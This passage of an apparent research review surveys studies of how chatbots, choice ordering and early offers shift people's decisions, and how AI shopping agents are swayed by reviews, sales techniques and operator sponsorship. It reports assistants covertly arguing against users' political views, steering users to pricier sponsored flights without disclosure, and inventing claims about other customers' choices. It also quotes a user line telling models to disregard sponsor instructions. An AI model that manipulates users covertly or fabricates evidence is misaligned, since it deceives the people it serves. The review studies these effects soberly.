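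In this study, 61% of participants noticed the steering. Among them, 67% chose product A when the assistant favoured it and 37% when it favoured B. Among those who did not notice, the shares were 76% and 31%. Noticing the steering therefore seems to protect people only partly, though those who noticed may already have been more suspicious.

In both experiments, researchers instructed the assistant to sell. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) also tested unmodified chatbots, with real purchases. Its 265 participants each received €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever they didn't spend. They used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. Those who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched, and the difference was largest with the modified version, at more than €1 on average.

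The extra money did not buy clothes with better Amazon ratings. It did not reflect greater trust either, since chatbot users reported less trust than the search group. They also found the task harder. Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending mainly to which products people saw. Amazon's search favours bestsellers, whereas the chatbots tended to suggest well-known brands, which often cost more. The modified version also used slightly warmer language. One shopper looking for a cheap black T-shirt was told that a pricier one "might save you in the long run".

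Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving value. But ratings are a weak measure of value for clothes because tastes differ, as they did for some of the celebrity quizzes. Someone who paid €1 more for a brand she likes may have got what she wanted. The reported comparison is of average spending between groups, so it can't show whether anyone spent more than she had planned. It does suggest that an assistant can shift choices without being instructed to, by drawing its suggestions from a different part of the market.

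### Opinions before and after a chatbot

Researchers can measure how each person's preferences change by asking for them before the person uses an assistant. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with opinions on American defence spending. In 2024, participants rated on an eight-point scale whether spending should fall or rise, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4 models, and then gave a second rating. One chatbot argued for less spending, another argued for more, and a third discussed the subject neutrally. The first two both appealed to fiscal responsibility and were designed to use the same accurate facts.

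| Chatbot | Average change | Change compared with the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for less spending | −0.44 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Neutral | −0.25 | – |
| Argued for more spending | +0.18 | +0.43 |

People who heard arguments for cuts moved significantly towards cuts, but people who had a balanced conversation with the neutral chatbot also moved in that direction, perhaps because any discussion of the budget reminds people what else the money could buy. Compared with the neutral chatbot, only the chatbot that argued for more spending had a clear effect, of less than half a point.

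Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot's position when its argument clashed with their values. Of the 35 conservatives who heard arguments for cuts, 12 ended up wanting more spending than before. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. Among liberals who heard the case for more spending, 11% moved towards cuts, slightly fewer than the 13% who did so after a neutral conversation. About half of these liberals didn't change their rating, which shows that the argument failed to persuade them but not that it backfired.

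The study also lost 178 of its 514 recruits, who dropped out or did not complete enough of the conversation or the survey. If people who disliked a chatbot's argument were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

### Options that already match what people asked for

An assistant can also recommend only options that fit a person's stated preferences and then influence the choice among them. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) studied this in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, with 529 people choosing instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. A language model wrote the explanation for each recommendation to fit the participants' answers, although they did not talk to a chatbot.

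Participants first selected the features they wanted, such as a pool, Wi-Fi or a dark roast, and ranked them by importance. The software then showed them four options that matched their most important features equally well. Two also had a verified environmental advantage, which was recyclable or similar packaging for coffee and an official certificate for hotels. The researchers hid brands, prices and ratings so that people could choose only by the features and the explanations.

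In one group, the explanations mentioned only the features the participant had asked for. In a second, they also plainly stated the environmental advantage, such as a hotel's "Green Key certification", but choices were essentially unchanged. A third group read about the benefit, such as the environmental harm that a certified hotel avoids, and 69% chose a greener option, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. A fourth group read that many similar customers had chosen the option for its packaging or certificate, and 67% chose a greener one.

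These people did not act against their stated preferences, since every option matched them equally well. The researchers had not asked them about the environment beforehand, to avoid drawing attention to it. The explanations may have reminded people of something they already cared about, or made it matter more than it otherwise would have. Learning that the advantage existed cannot fully account for their choices, because the plain explanations included that fact too. But the plain explanations did not say what the advantage meant, so someone who had never heard of Green Key learned more from the explanation that spelled out the benefit.

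The claims about other customers are more troubling. The hotel catalogue recorded facilities, location and certificates, but no bookings, so the model had no evidence for writing that many guests had chosen a hotel because of its certificate. The researchers checked the environmental claims carefully and found nearly all of them supported, but they did not check whether those guests existed. Anyone who reasonably treated other guests' choices as evidence would have been misled, like the participants who saw invented votes for loveseats.

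Because all four options matched people's requests equally well, the experiment can't show how far people would compromise on what they asked for. A traveller who wants quiet might choose a certified hotel over an equally quiet uncertified one, but reject the certified hotel if it were beside a motorway.

### Choosing whom to talk to next

Sometimes the assistant is one of the options. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant they didn't know. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other. After five minutes of text messages, participants chose which kind of partner they would want next time. The main analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude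 Opus 4.6.

Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference was in the same direction whether people had first asked for an AI or a human. Because people were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a person, this is strong evidence that the conversation itself changed what they chose.

The first choices show which group moved more:

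| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the change came from people who had talked to a human and then wanted to do so again. Adjusting for the groups' different starting points reduces the gap between them from about 25 points to 19. This breakdown is less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the two questions differed slightly and nobody answered both without a conversation in between. Still, the experiments are as much evidence that talking to a stranger makes people more willing to talk to strangers as that talking to an AI makes them less willing.

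Much of this looks like preference discovery. Many people who had asked for an AI expected a stranger to judge them, but participants who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. People who wanted a human and got one received less support than they had hoped for. However, a five-minute text chat with a stranger is poor evidence of what talking to a close friend would be like, so people could easily overgeneralize from the experience.

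The earlier choice still affected how people experienced the conversation. Those who had asked for an AI and got one rated it more highly than people rated a human partner. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI generally did not rate it more highly, though they were somewhat more satisfied. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the transcripts, and it rated the AI equally empathetic towards both groups, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies.

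In a longer study run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. One group discussed personal matters, another discussed impersonal ones, and a third discussed whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues. In the group that discussed personal matters, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. The group that chose its own topics shifted the same way. Neither share changed much in the group that discussed impersonal matters, so daily chatbot use alone does not seem to be enough to shift these choices.

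These results are less certain than those from the short experiments, because fewer than two-fifths of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. Among those who remained, only 20.2% of the impersonal group would have chosen an AI before the study, about 11 points fewer than in the personal group. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the group that had to do it. Shi and colleagues still found a clear difference between the groups after adjusting for people's first answers, but that adjustment doesn't account for how the people who left would have changed.

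## Evidence from real sign-ups, admissions and everyday chatbot use

Most participants in the experiments so far had only small stakes, such as an ebook or a few dollars. Researchers have also followed people who were opening an account, choosing a school or university, or using a chatbot for everyday tasks. In the main studies, what each person saw, or when, was close to random, so researchers could estimate its effect.

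### Choosing a digital wallet

In autumn 2014, a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered all 4,494 undergraduates $100 each in Bitcoin to encourage its use on campus. To collect the money, students had to choose a digital wallet, the software that holds the currency. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) used data from the sign-up process to compare what 3,108 students said about privacy with what they then did about it.

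Students first rated how much it mattered to them whether their peers, the wallet provider or the government could track their transactions. They then saw four wallets in random order. Bank-like wallets could keep transactions off Bitcoin's public ledger, but the provider saw them all and might have to share them with the government. Open-source wallets offered more privacy from companies and the government but recorded every transaction publicly under a pseudonym, so no wallet gave the most privacy from everyone. Bank-like wallets also came with a phone app and made it easy to change Bitcoin into dollars.

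When a bank-like wallet headed the list, 78% of students chose one, compared with 65% otherwise. Electrum, the wallet that would be hardest for the government to track, was chosen by 12% of students when it came first and 8% when it came lower down. The order was random, so a wallet's position carried no information about it, although some students may have taken the top one for a recommendation. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with cookie banners, similarly found that putting some options behind extra clicks made people much more likely to choose the ones that were easier to reach.

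List order affected students about equally whether or not they had said they cared about privacy. But how much they said they cared did not predict their choices, even when the most private wallet came first. For example, students who said they cared a lot about hiding transactions from the provider were no more likely than others to choose a wallet that hid them. Since stated preferences made no visible difference to begin with, it would be misleading to say that list order pulled students away from them.

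That may be because each rating concerned a single feature and, like the traveller's remark about quiet, didn't show how much the student cared about everything else. Also, no wallet offered privacy from everyone, so a student who wanted that had to give up some privacy.

A random half of the students also saw a table comparing the wallets on privacy, security and convenience. The regression results of Athey and colleagues imply that these shares chose a bank-like wallet:

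| What students saw | Bank-like wallet first | Another wallet first |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions only | 73% | 56% |
| Comparison table as well | 82% | 74% |

The table cut the effect of list order from 18 percentage points to 8. It also made students more likely to choose bank-like wallets, even though it showed how much the provider and the government could see. The students may have thought the convenience was worth the loss of privacy, or cared more about keeping transactions off the public ledger.

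Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) conclude in the published version of the study, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, that more information about privacy trade-offs does not make people more likely to follow their stated privacy preferences. This is compatible with the smaller effect of list order, because students can rely less on the order without giving privacy more weight.

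### Pizza and reassurance

The sign-up form also asked students for the email addresses of five friends. The researchers treated giving only invalid addresses as a sign that a student was protecting friends' privacy. A random half of the students then got a second question offering a free pizza if they named three friends to share it with. Among these students, the share who gave only invalid addresses fell from 5% on the first question to 2.5% on the second. The drop was about the same regardless of what they had said about privacy.

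This is weak evidence that people abandon their principles for a pizza. Fewer than 3 students in 100 changed their behaviour, because nearly all had already given real addresses without being offered anything. The two questions also had different purposes, and no control group answered a second time without the offer of pizza. The addresses were hardly secret either, since the researchers checked them against MIT's online directory.

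In another part of the experiment, a random half of the students read extra text about how encryption software could keep "prying eyes" away from messages. The software protected only the message in which a student sent the club her wallet's address, not her later Bitcoin transactions. Athey and colleagues expected the text to make students more careful about privacy, but it seems to have made them less careful. Among users of bank-like wallets, the share who avoided linking the wallet to a bank account fell from about 88% to 85%. The share of Bitcoin users who took steps to make their transactions harder to trace fell from 2.3% to 1.2%. Both differences were only borderline significant, so the evidence that reassurance made students careless is tentative.

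### Two readings of the wallet results

Athey and colleagues point out that their results support two opposed views. One is that students meant what they said about privacy, but small rewards, obstacles and misleading reassurance led them to act against their interests. In that case, people need more protection than a privacy notice and a choice. The other is that students can easily say in a survey that privacy matters, but they showed how little they valued it when protecting it became slightly inconvenient. Laws based on such surveys would then protect something people barely want, at a cost to businesses.

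Neither view fits all the evidence. If a student would choose a bank-like wallet only when it came first, her choice doesn't reveal a preference for that wallet, which is a problem for the second view. More than half of the students also made the extra effort to try to add encryption, so they evidently cared somewhat about privacy or security, though only about half of those who tried succeeded. But the comparison table moved students towards bank-like wallets, so many of them probably chose one for considered reasons.

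*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) offers a third explanation, based on an online field experiment, that the apparent inconsistency comes from uncertainty about risk. A student who can't estimate what a company might do with her data has no clear way to weigh privacy against convenience, however much she cares about both.

### Early offers from German universities

Applicants to German universities rank programmes they might attend, so a change of mind is easier to identify than it was with wallets. Many oversubscribed programmes use a national clearinghouse, through which each applicant can apply to up to 12 programmes. The clearinghouse records her initial ranking in mid-July. Over the next 34 days, she receives offers as universities finish processing applications, and she can keep changing her ranking. She can accept an offer and leave, or hold several without risk, because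 universities can't withdraw them. When this period ends, a computer makes further offers for the remaining places, and each applicant still taking part gets whichever of her offers is highest in her final ranking.

Grenet, He and Kübler (2021), in *Decentralizing Centralized Matching Markets*, studied 21,711 applicants from 2015 who accepted a place and could have had at least one other. On average, an applicant had a 38.5% chance of accepting any particular programme open to her. An offer during the 34-day early-offer period raised that chance by 8.7 percentage points, or by 11.8 points in total if it was also the first offer she received. The first early offer had the same effect as moving the university 79 kilometres closer to her home, compared with an average distance of 126 kilometres.

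The timing of offers depended mostly on how quickly admissions offices worked. Early offers did not come from better programmes, and the very earliest came from slightly less desirable ones. In July, applicants had not ranked programmes that made early offers any higher, but by the final ranking in August, being the first to make an offer had raised a programme's chance of being ranked top by about 11 percentage points.

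The July rankings are an imperfect record of preferences, because the clearinghouse by default lists programmes in the order applications arrive, and about two-thirds of these applicants had not rearranged their list by mid-July. Some may have applied to their favourite first, but others may not have thought about the order. The effect of early offers was very similar among applicants who had rearranged their list, which suggests that it doesn't depend on careless rankings.

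Grenet and colleagues attribute the effect to preference discovery. Finding out about a university takes effort, which is wasted if the university then rejects the applicant. Suppose the effort is equivalent to losing 2 points of satisfaction, and an applicant expects to gain 3 points from the research if the university admits her. With an even chance of admission, her expected gain is only 1.5 points, so she doesn't do the research. Once she has an offer, the expected gain rises to 3 points and the research is worthwhile. In their model, researching a university makes her more likely to accept its offer.

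A survey of students supports this account. Many had not yet formed preferences between programmes when the procedure began, and they tended to spend more time learning about universities that had made them an early offer.

Applicants could hold an offer and wait for others without giving anything up, so the burden of switching is unlikely to explain their choices. Further tests made it unlikely that the choices were due to fear of getting no better offer, a wish for a head start in looking for housing, pleasure at being ranked highly by a university, or dislike of being placed by a computer.

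Attachment is harder to rule out. After holding an offer for two weeks, an applicant might picture herself living in that city and read more about the university because she already likes the idea. The survey also found that early offers influenced how students saw the programmes, which fits both learning and attachment. The evidence that early offers change choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so through learning.

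The study appeared in a journal in 2022 as *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*. Rosmer (2024), in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*, reproduced its main claims with two statistical programs, and for one of them rebuilt the dataset from scratch. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the reproduction doesn't show whether learning or attachment does.

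Even if early offers affect applicants only through learning, they can lead to worse choices. An applicant may look closely at whichever university makes the first offer and never research one that would have suited her better. In the model, she can end up worse off than if she had had to finalize her ranking before any offers went out.

Grenet and colleagues propose sending all the early offers on the same day, so that applicants know which universities are available before deciding which to look into. In their simulations, 72% of students would be better off and 21% worse off than under a system with no early offers. Compared with the existing German procedure, 42% would be better off and 37% worse off.

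### Second thoughts about New York schools

Families in New York City can also reconsider a ranking, but only after they learn their child's high school assignment. In the 2004–05 school year, 91,289 applicants each ranked up to 12 of the city's more than 700 high school programmes. The city then assigned places, using lotteries to break ties. About five months after first applying, families could name up to three other schools they wanted to move to, without risking the place they had.

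Narita's *Match or Mismatch* (2015) found that 7% of applicants asked to move to a different school. About 5% of all applicants asked for a school they had first ranked below the one they were given, or had not ranked at all. Most of these changes can't have been tactical, because the assignment method rewards honest rankings and about four-fifths of these families had room on their first list for the school they now wanted.

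Most families who asked to change schools said they had learned something new about schools or about what they wanted from one. Many mentioned how long or unpleasant the journey would be. Fewer than 5% said they had moved house, and fewer than 5% said they had made a mistake the first time. There was no retest control, so ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for some of the reversals. But random changes of mind wouldn't explain why the schools on the second lists were over 20% closer to home on average and academically no worse.

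Families who stayed might have been content, or they might have thought a move wasn't worth the paperwork. The lotteries helped Narita separate these possibilities. In a simplified version with only two schools, a lottery gives some families their first choice and others their second. In the first group, the families who want to move are those whose favourite has changed, and in the second, they are those whose favourite hasn't. Because the lottery made the groups alike, the same share of each should have changed favourites, so the shares of the two groups that want to move should add up to 100%.

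Now suppose that only 3% of the first group and 12% of the second group apply to move. If the paperwork deters both groups equally, the sum of these figures means that about 15% of the families who want to move apply. It also means that 3 in every 15 families, or 20%, have changed their favourite, although very few of them have shown it by applying. The full model does a similar calculation with many schools and allows the paperwork to deter some families more than others.

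Families may also become attached to the school they were given. To separate attachment from the trouble of applying, Narita used the school lists submitted by families who asked to move. Once a parent is filling in the form, adding another school takes almost no effort, so a parent who leaves a space blank presumably prefers the assigned school to all those left off the list. About 40% of these families left at least one of the three spaces blank. According to the model's estimates, both attachment and the trouble of applying kept many families where they were.

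The model predicts that 30% to 40% of families would have asked to move if asking had taken no effort. More than 20% would have asked for a school they had earlier ranked lower or left out, at least four times the share who did. Two versions of the model, with different assumptions about what families expected from the process, produced similar estimates. However, these figures rely on inferences about families who did nothing, and the model assumes that they had no misconceptions left by spring.

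The model also fits equally well with two explanations of what families learned. They may have found out how far away a school was, which would be new information about the school. Or they may have always known the distance and found out how much they minded the journey, which would be preference discovery.

Many pupils only find out that a school doesn't suit them once they are there. Oosterbeek, Rozsos and van der Klaauw (2025), in *School choice, school switching, and optimal assignment*, followed 42,782 pupils in Amsterdam and found that 18% later changed secondary school. Pupils who had got their first choice were almost as likely to change as those who had not. About a third of the changes coincided with signs of poor academic performance, so some pupils probably changed because they were struggling academically, not because they had revised their view of the school.

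Some of these changes were predictable from the start. Oosterbeek and colleagues modelled which schools a pupil would probably like, based on factors such as family background and distance from home. Pupils whose first choice was unlikely under this model were more likely to leave it. Among pupils who got their first choice, the researchers could identify over 60% of those who would later leave. An early ranking can therefore show signs that it is unreliable, though an unusual choice may still be right for the pupil.

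### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these cases, people received something relevant to a decision they had to make. But someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may never give it a chance to influence a particular opinion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters.

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions limited it to arguing briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used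 the same chatbot without these instructions, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote about a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

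Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it. After five weeks, only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. Participants were also paid for having at least ten conversations a week, so the chatbot probably had more chances than it would in ordinary use.

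But rarity explains only a small part of the tenfold gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

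What the chatbot said probably mattered more. In the covert conversations, it usually mentioned basic income only in a short aside, with a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open ones. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to spend a whole conversation discussing social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favourably to some people and even-handedly to others. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations.

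Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their views straight after it, while those in the covert group might last have heard the argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, and people with recent openings may differ from others, so the result is only suggestive. In the social media test, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 over three weeks. A follow-up survey could have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but Velez and colleagues cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

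| Type of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert mentions, whole group | 0.034 |
| Covert mentions, people reached | 0.068 |
| Covert mentions, people reached who had an opening in the last day | 0.14 |
| Slanted conversation on an assigned topic | 0.168 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

Participants also partly noticed the covert persuasion. They were slightly more likely than people using the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully or more often might persuade more people but would also risk losing more customers.

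### Advice people seek just before choosing

The experiment concerned opinions about a policy, and participants had nothing to buy or decide. Its result is somewhat reassuring about assistants that make passing suggestions during unrelated conversations. For example, a chatbot that occasionally praised a hotel chain to users who asked for homework help would probably persuade few of them to book a room.

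A traveller who asks an assistant where to stay has raised the subject herself, the whole conversation is about it, and she may book a few minutes later. Her situation is much more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of passing remarks, and closer still to the book-choice experiment, where a sales pitch raised the share of people choosing a promoted book by about 41 percentage points. She may also have no settled view of the hotels, and the assistant decides which ones she sees. Biased advice could therefore affect her booking more than the small effect of the covert mentions suggests.

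An assistant's influence on a whole market also depends on how many people ask it for advice. If one traveller in ten asked before booking, and biased advice raised a hotel's share by 41 points among those who asked, its share of all bookings would rise by only about 4 points, though the effect on those who asked would be no smaller. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. Requests for shopping advice may be far more common, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an assistant could influence a purchase.

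## Tests of AI agents that choose on a person's behalf

Suppose the traveller asks an AI agent to book the cheapest quiet guesthouse with free cancellation, and the agent reads the reviews, badges and rankings instead of her. Her stated preference stays fixed, so if the agent books somewhere noisy, the mistake is the agent's.

Departures from stated preferences are easier to measure in AI agents than in people. Researchers can write an instruction that only one product satisfies and count any other purchase as an error. They can also give the same model the same task in separate conversations, with and without reviews, to come close to observing what it would have bought had it not seen them. But this works only if the instruction determines the choice. If a traveller asks for "somewhere nice", the agent has to decide what that means, and it can reasonably use reviews to do so.

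### Reviews that should make no difference

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave five language models 24 shopping tasks with one right answer. The model saw the prices and specifications of two products and had to pick the cheapest one that met every requirement. The wrong product either failed a requirement or cost more. In some runs the model first read a review about something the user hadn't asked for, such as the packaging. The reviews changed the probability of picking the wrong product by these amounts:

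| Product reviewed | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Right product | +0.2 points | +2.4 points |
| Wrong product | +19.2 points | +17.1 points |

The main comparison averaged the two cases in which a review favoured the wrong product, by praising it or criticising its rival. The probability of a wrong choice more than doubled, rising by about 11 percentage points. The rise was larger when the wrong product failed a requirement (13.5 points) than when it was only more expensive (8.1 points).

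Which product the review was about mattered far more than what the review said. Switching the review from the right product to the wrong one raised the probability of an error by 16.89 percentage points, while switching from criticism to praise raised the reviewed product's chance of being chosen by only 2.19 points. Even a complaint about the wrong product's box made the models more likely to buy that product. Reviews of the right product didn't help it in the same way, perhaps partly because the models already picked it about nine times in ten.

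All five models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and answered without reasoning first. Zheng and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, only on workplace decisions without a right answer, such as whether to check something once more. Reading about past failures or successes shifted those choices by up to 50 points. But someone who reads about defects may have a reason to be careful, so these results, unlike those from the shopping tasks, can't show whether the shift was an error or learning.

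### Preferences that work like switches

Earlier experiments seem to suggest the opposite. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models from 2025 or earlier choose between pairs of products on a simulated shopping site. When no preference was stated, the product information shown strongly affected most models' choices. In 14 of the 17, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection, typically by 30 to 80 percentage points. When ratings and prices were equal, sentences such as "This product is a best seller!" often raised that chance by 10 to 60 percentage points.

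Thirty people who chose between the same products responded much less than the agents did. Ratings shifted their choices by 5 points, and the added sentences shifted them by 10. This difference doesn't show that the agents were worse shoppers, because always taking the better-rated of two otherwise similar products is sensible, and the participants may not have read closely while clicking through fifty hypothetical purchases.

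Cherep and colleagues then added a line about the user. The agents almost entirely stopped responding to expert recommendations when told that she didn't trust experts. When told that she valued these recommendations highly, they followed them nearly every time and largely ignored price and ratings.

These results are compatible with the finding that irrelevant reviews made the models' choices worse. In the tasks with one right answer, the models still favoured the right product under every kind of review, so the instruction remained the strongest influence there too. The user profiles also told the agent how to treat the cue that the researchers were varying. A shopper who lists her requirements doesn't usually think to tell the agent to ignore remarks about packaging.

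Following one preference so strictly can be a mistake. With some of the weights in the farm and harbour example, the traveller cared most about quiet but still preferred the harbour overall. An agent that is told "quiet matters most" and considers only quiet will book the farm, even though she prefers the harbour.

### Putting a price on a seller's cue

Researchers usually measure the effect of a cue, such as a "best-seller" badge, by how often an AI agent picks the product that carries it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure the effect as a price premium instead. They start with two products that match on price, rating and specifications, and add one sentence to one of the listings. They record how often the agent picks that product, then raise its price in steps, from 2% to 26% above the other product's. The cue's price equivalent is the premium at which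 the agent picks the product half the time.

GPT-4o still chose headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" half the time when they cost 12.9% more than a rival pair. At that rate, the description would let a seller charge about $17 more for a $130 pair.

| Sentence added for GPT-4o | Chosen at equal price | Price equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
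| A neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 72% | 22.3% |

The first two sentences look equally effective at equal prices, because a product can't be chosen more than 100% of the time. Raising the price shows that one is worth about six times as much as the other. The choice rates at equal prices also rank the last two sentences in the wrong order. The claim of low stock nearly always decides the choice when prices are equal, but almost any saving outweighs it. The sentence about returns decides the choice less often, but it takes a much larger price difference to outweigh it.

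Choice rates can also make a habit of picking the first option look like indifference. Researchers show each product first in half of the trials, so an agent that always takes the first option picks each product 50% of the time, as an agent with no preference would. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, took the first option in about 97% of trials, so Buecheler and colleagues could not calculate a meaningful price equivalent for it. GPT-4o favored the first option only slightly, taking it in 56% of trials.

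A price equivalent is an imperfect measure of a cue's influence because it also depends on how sensitive the agent is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro, shown two identical products, picked the one that cost 10% more in 44% of trials. It also kept choosing the best-seller at more than twice the price, which reflects its insensitivity to price more than the strength of the best-seller claim.

These results do not yet show an agent departing from an instruction, because the prompt said only that a customer wanted headphones or a coffee machine. If 10,000 people really bought the headphones, that is some evidence that they are good. The sentences about returns are different because they state the same fact in two ways, so their price equivalent of 22.3% reflects only the framing. The method could also test obedience directly. If the traveller asks for the cheapest room that meets her requirements,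 every cue should have a price equivalent of zero.

### Agents with two sets of instructions

The pressure on an agent can also come from the company that runs it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, put 23 models in charge of a flight-booking service. The company's standing instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one that cost little more than half as much.

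Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, about 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off, compared with 49% of those who seemed poorer. The users hadn't said they wanted the cheaper flight, though few would probably have objected to it.

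In another test, the user did state a preference, by asking to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in roughly nine cases out of ten. Mentioning an alternative doesn't override the user's choice and might help her, but the models often didn't disclose that the other airline was paying for the mention.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten newer open-weight models and two older OpenAI ones, and tried four short additions to the user's message. These were the shares of trials in which the models recommended the sponsored flight:

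| What the user added | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations, but the table itself probably contributed little. The same message told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well. Nobody tested a request for a table without that instruction. The sponsor's influence depended on the user not stating her preference.

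The starting figure of 46.9% depends on the language model that Maier and colleagues used to classify the replies. Two other models gave shares of 65% and 71% for the same text. The choice of model hardly changed the effect of the additions.

### Shops arranged to sell something else

Stating a preference clearly is enough when an agent is choosing between two flights, but much less effective when it has a whole shop to search. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces, including a holiday-rental site and a general store, in which agents had to search, compare and buy. Each request listed firm requirements, such as a maximum price, and qualities to maximise or minimise. Exactly one product met every requirement and was the best on every quality, so the agent never needed to guess how the user would trade one quality against another.

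Agents from five model families bought the right product 78.6% of the time in the ordinary version of the shops. The researchers then added eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, countdowns and fees that appear late. The rate fell to 17.3%, even though the products, prices and requests stayed the same and none of the information was false.

Running all eight techniques at once is a stress test, and the shops never promoted the best product, though a real shop sometimes might. But single techniques also caused many wrong purchases. In the general store, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort always bought the right product without any techniques in use. Sponsored placement alone reduced that to 63%, a biased search ranking to 75% and late fees to 83%.

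With all eight techniques running, more reasoning raised the same model's success rate from 52% at low effort to 90% at high effort. Li and colleagues then expanded the catalogue to 2,112 products on 88 pages. The high-effort agent still succeeded 90% of the time in the ordinary shop, but it failed in all 50 attempts in the biased one. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. *Revealed Attention* describes the same mistake in a shopper who never sees her favourite because it is on page two.

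Failing to look only partly explains agents' choices. In one test, the researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

Agents also assumed priorities that users hadn't stated. When a request mentioned two qualities, such as a laptop's weight and its battery life, the agent usually bought the product that was best on the first quality, among those it had looked at. Reversing the order of the qualities changed which product it bought. This reading isn't absurd, since people often mention the more important thing first, but several agents explained their choices as though the user had asked for that priority.

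Two additions to the software together raised the agent's success rate in the large biased shop from 0% to 80%. One made the agent write down the request before it started browsing, and the other let it check, before paying, whether it had searched enough and resolved any missing facts. Putting the same advice in the agent's instructions raised the rate to only 13%. The success rate was 7% with the written request alone and 67% with the check alone, so the main problem in this shop was that the agent stopped searching too early, not that it forgot what the user wanted.

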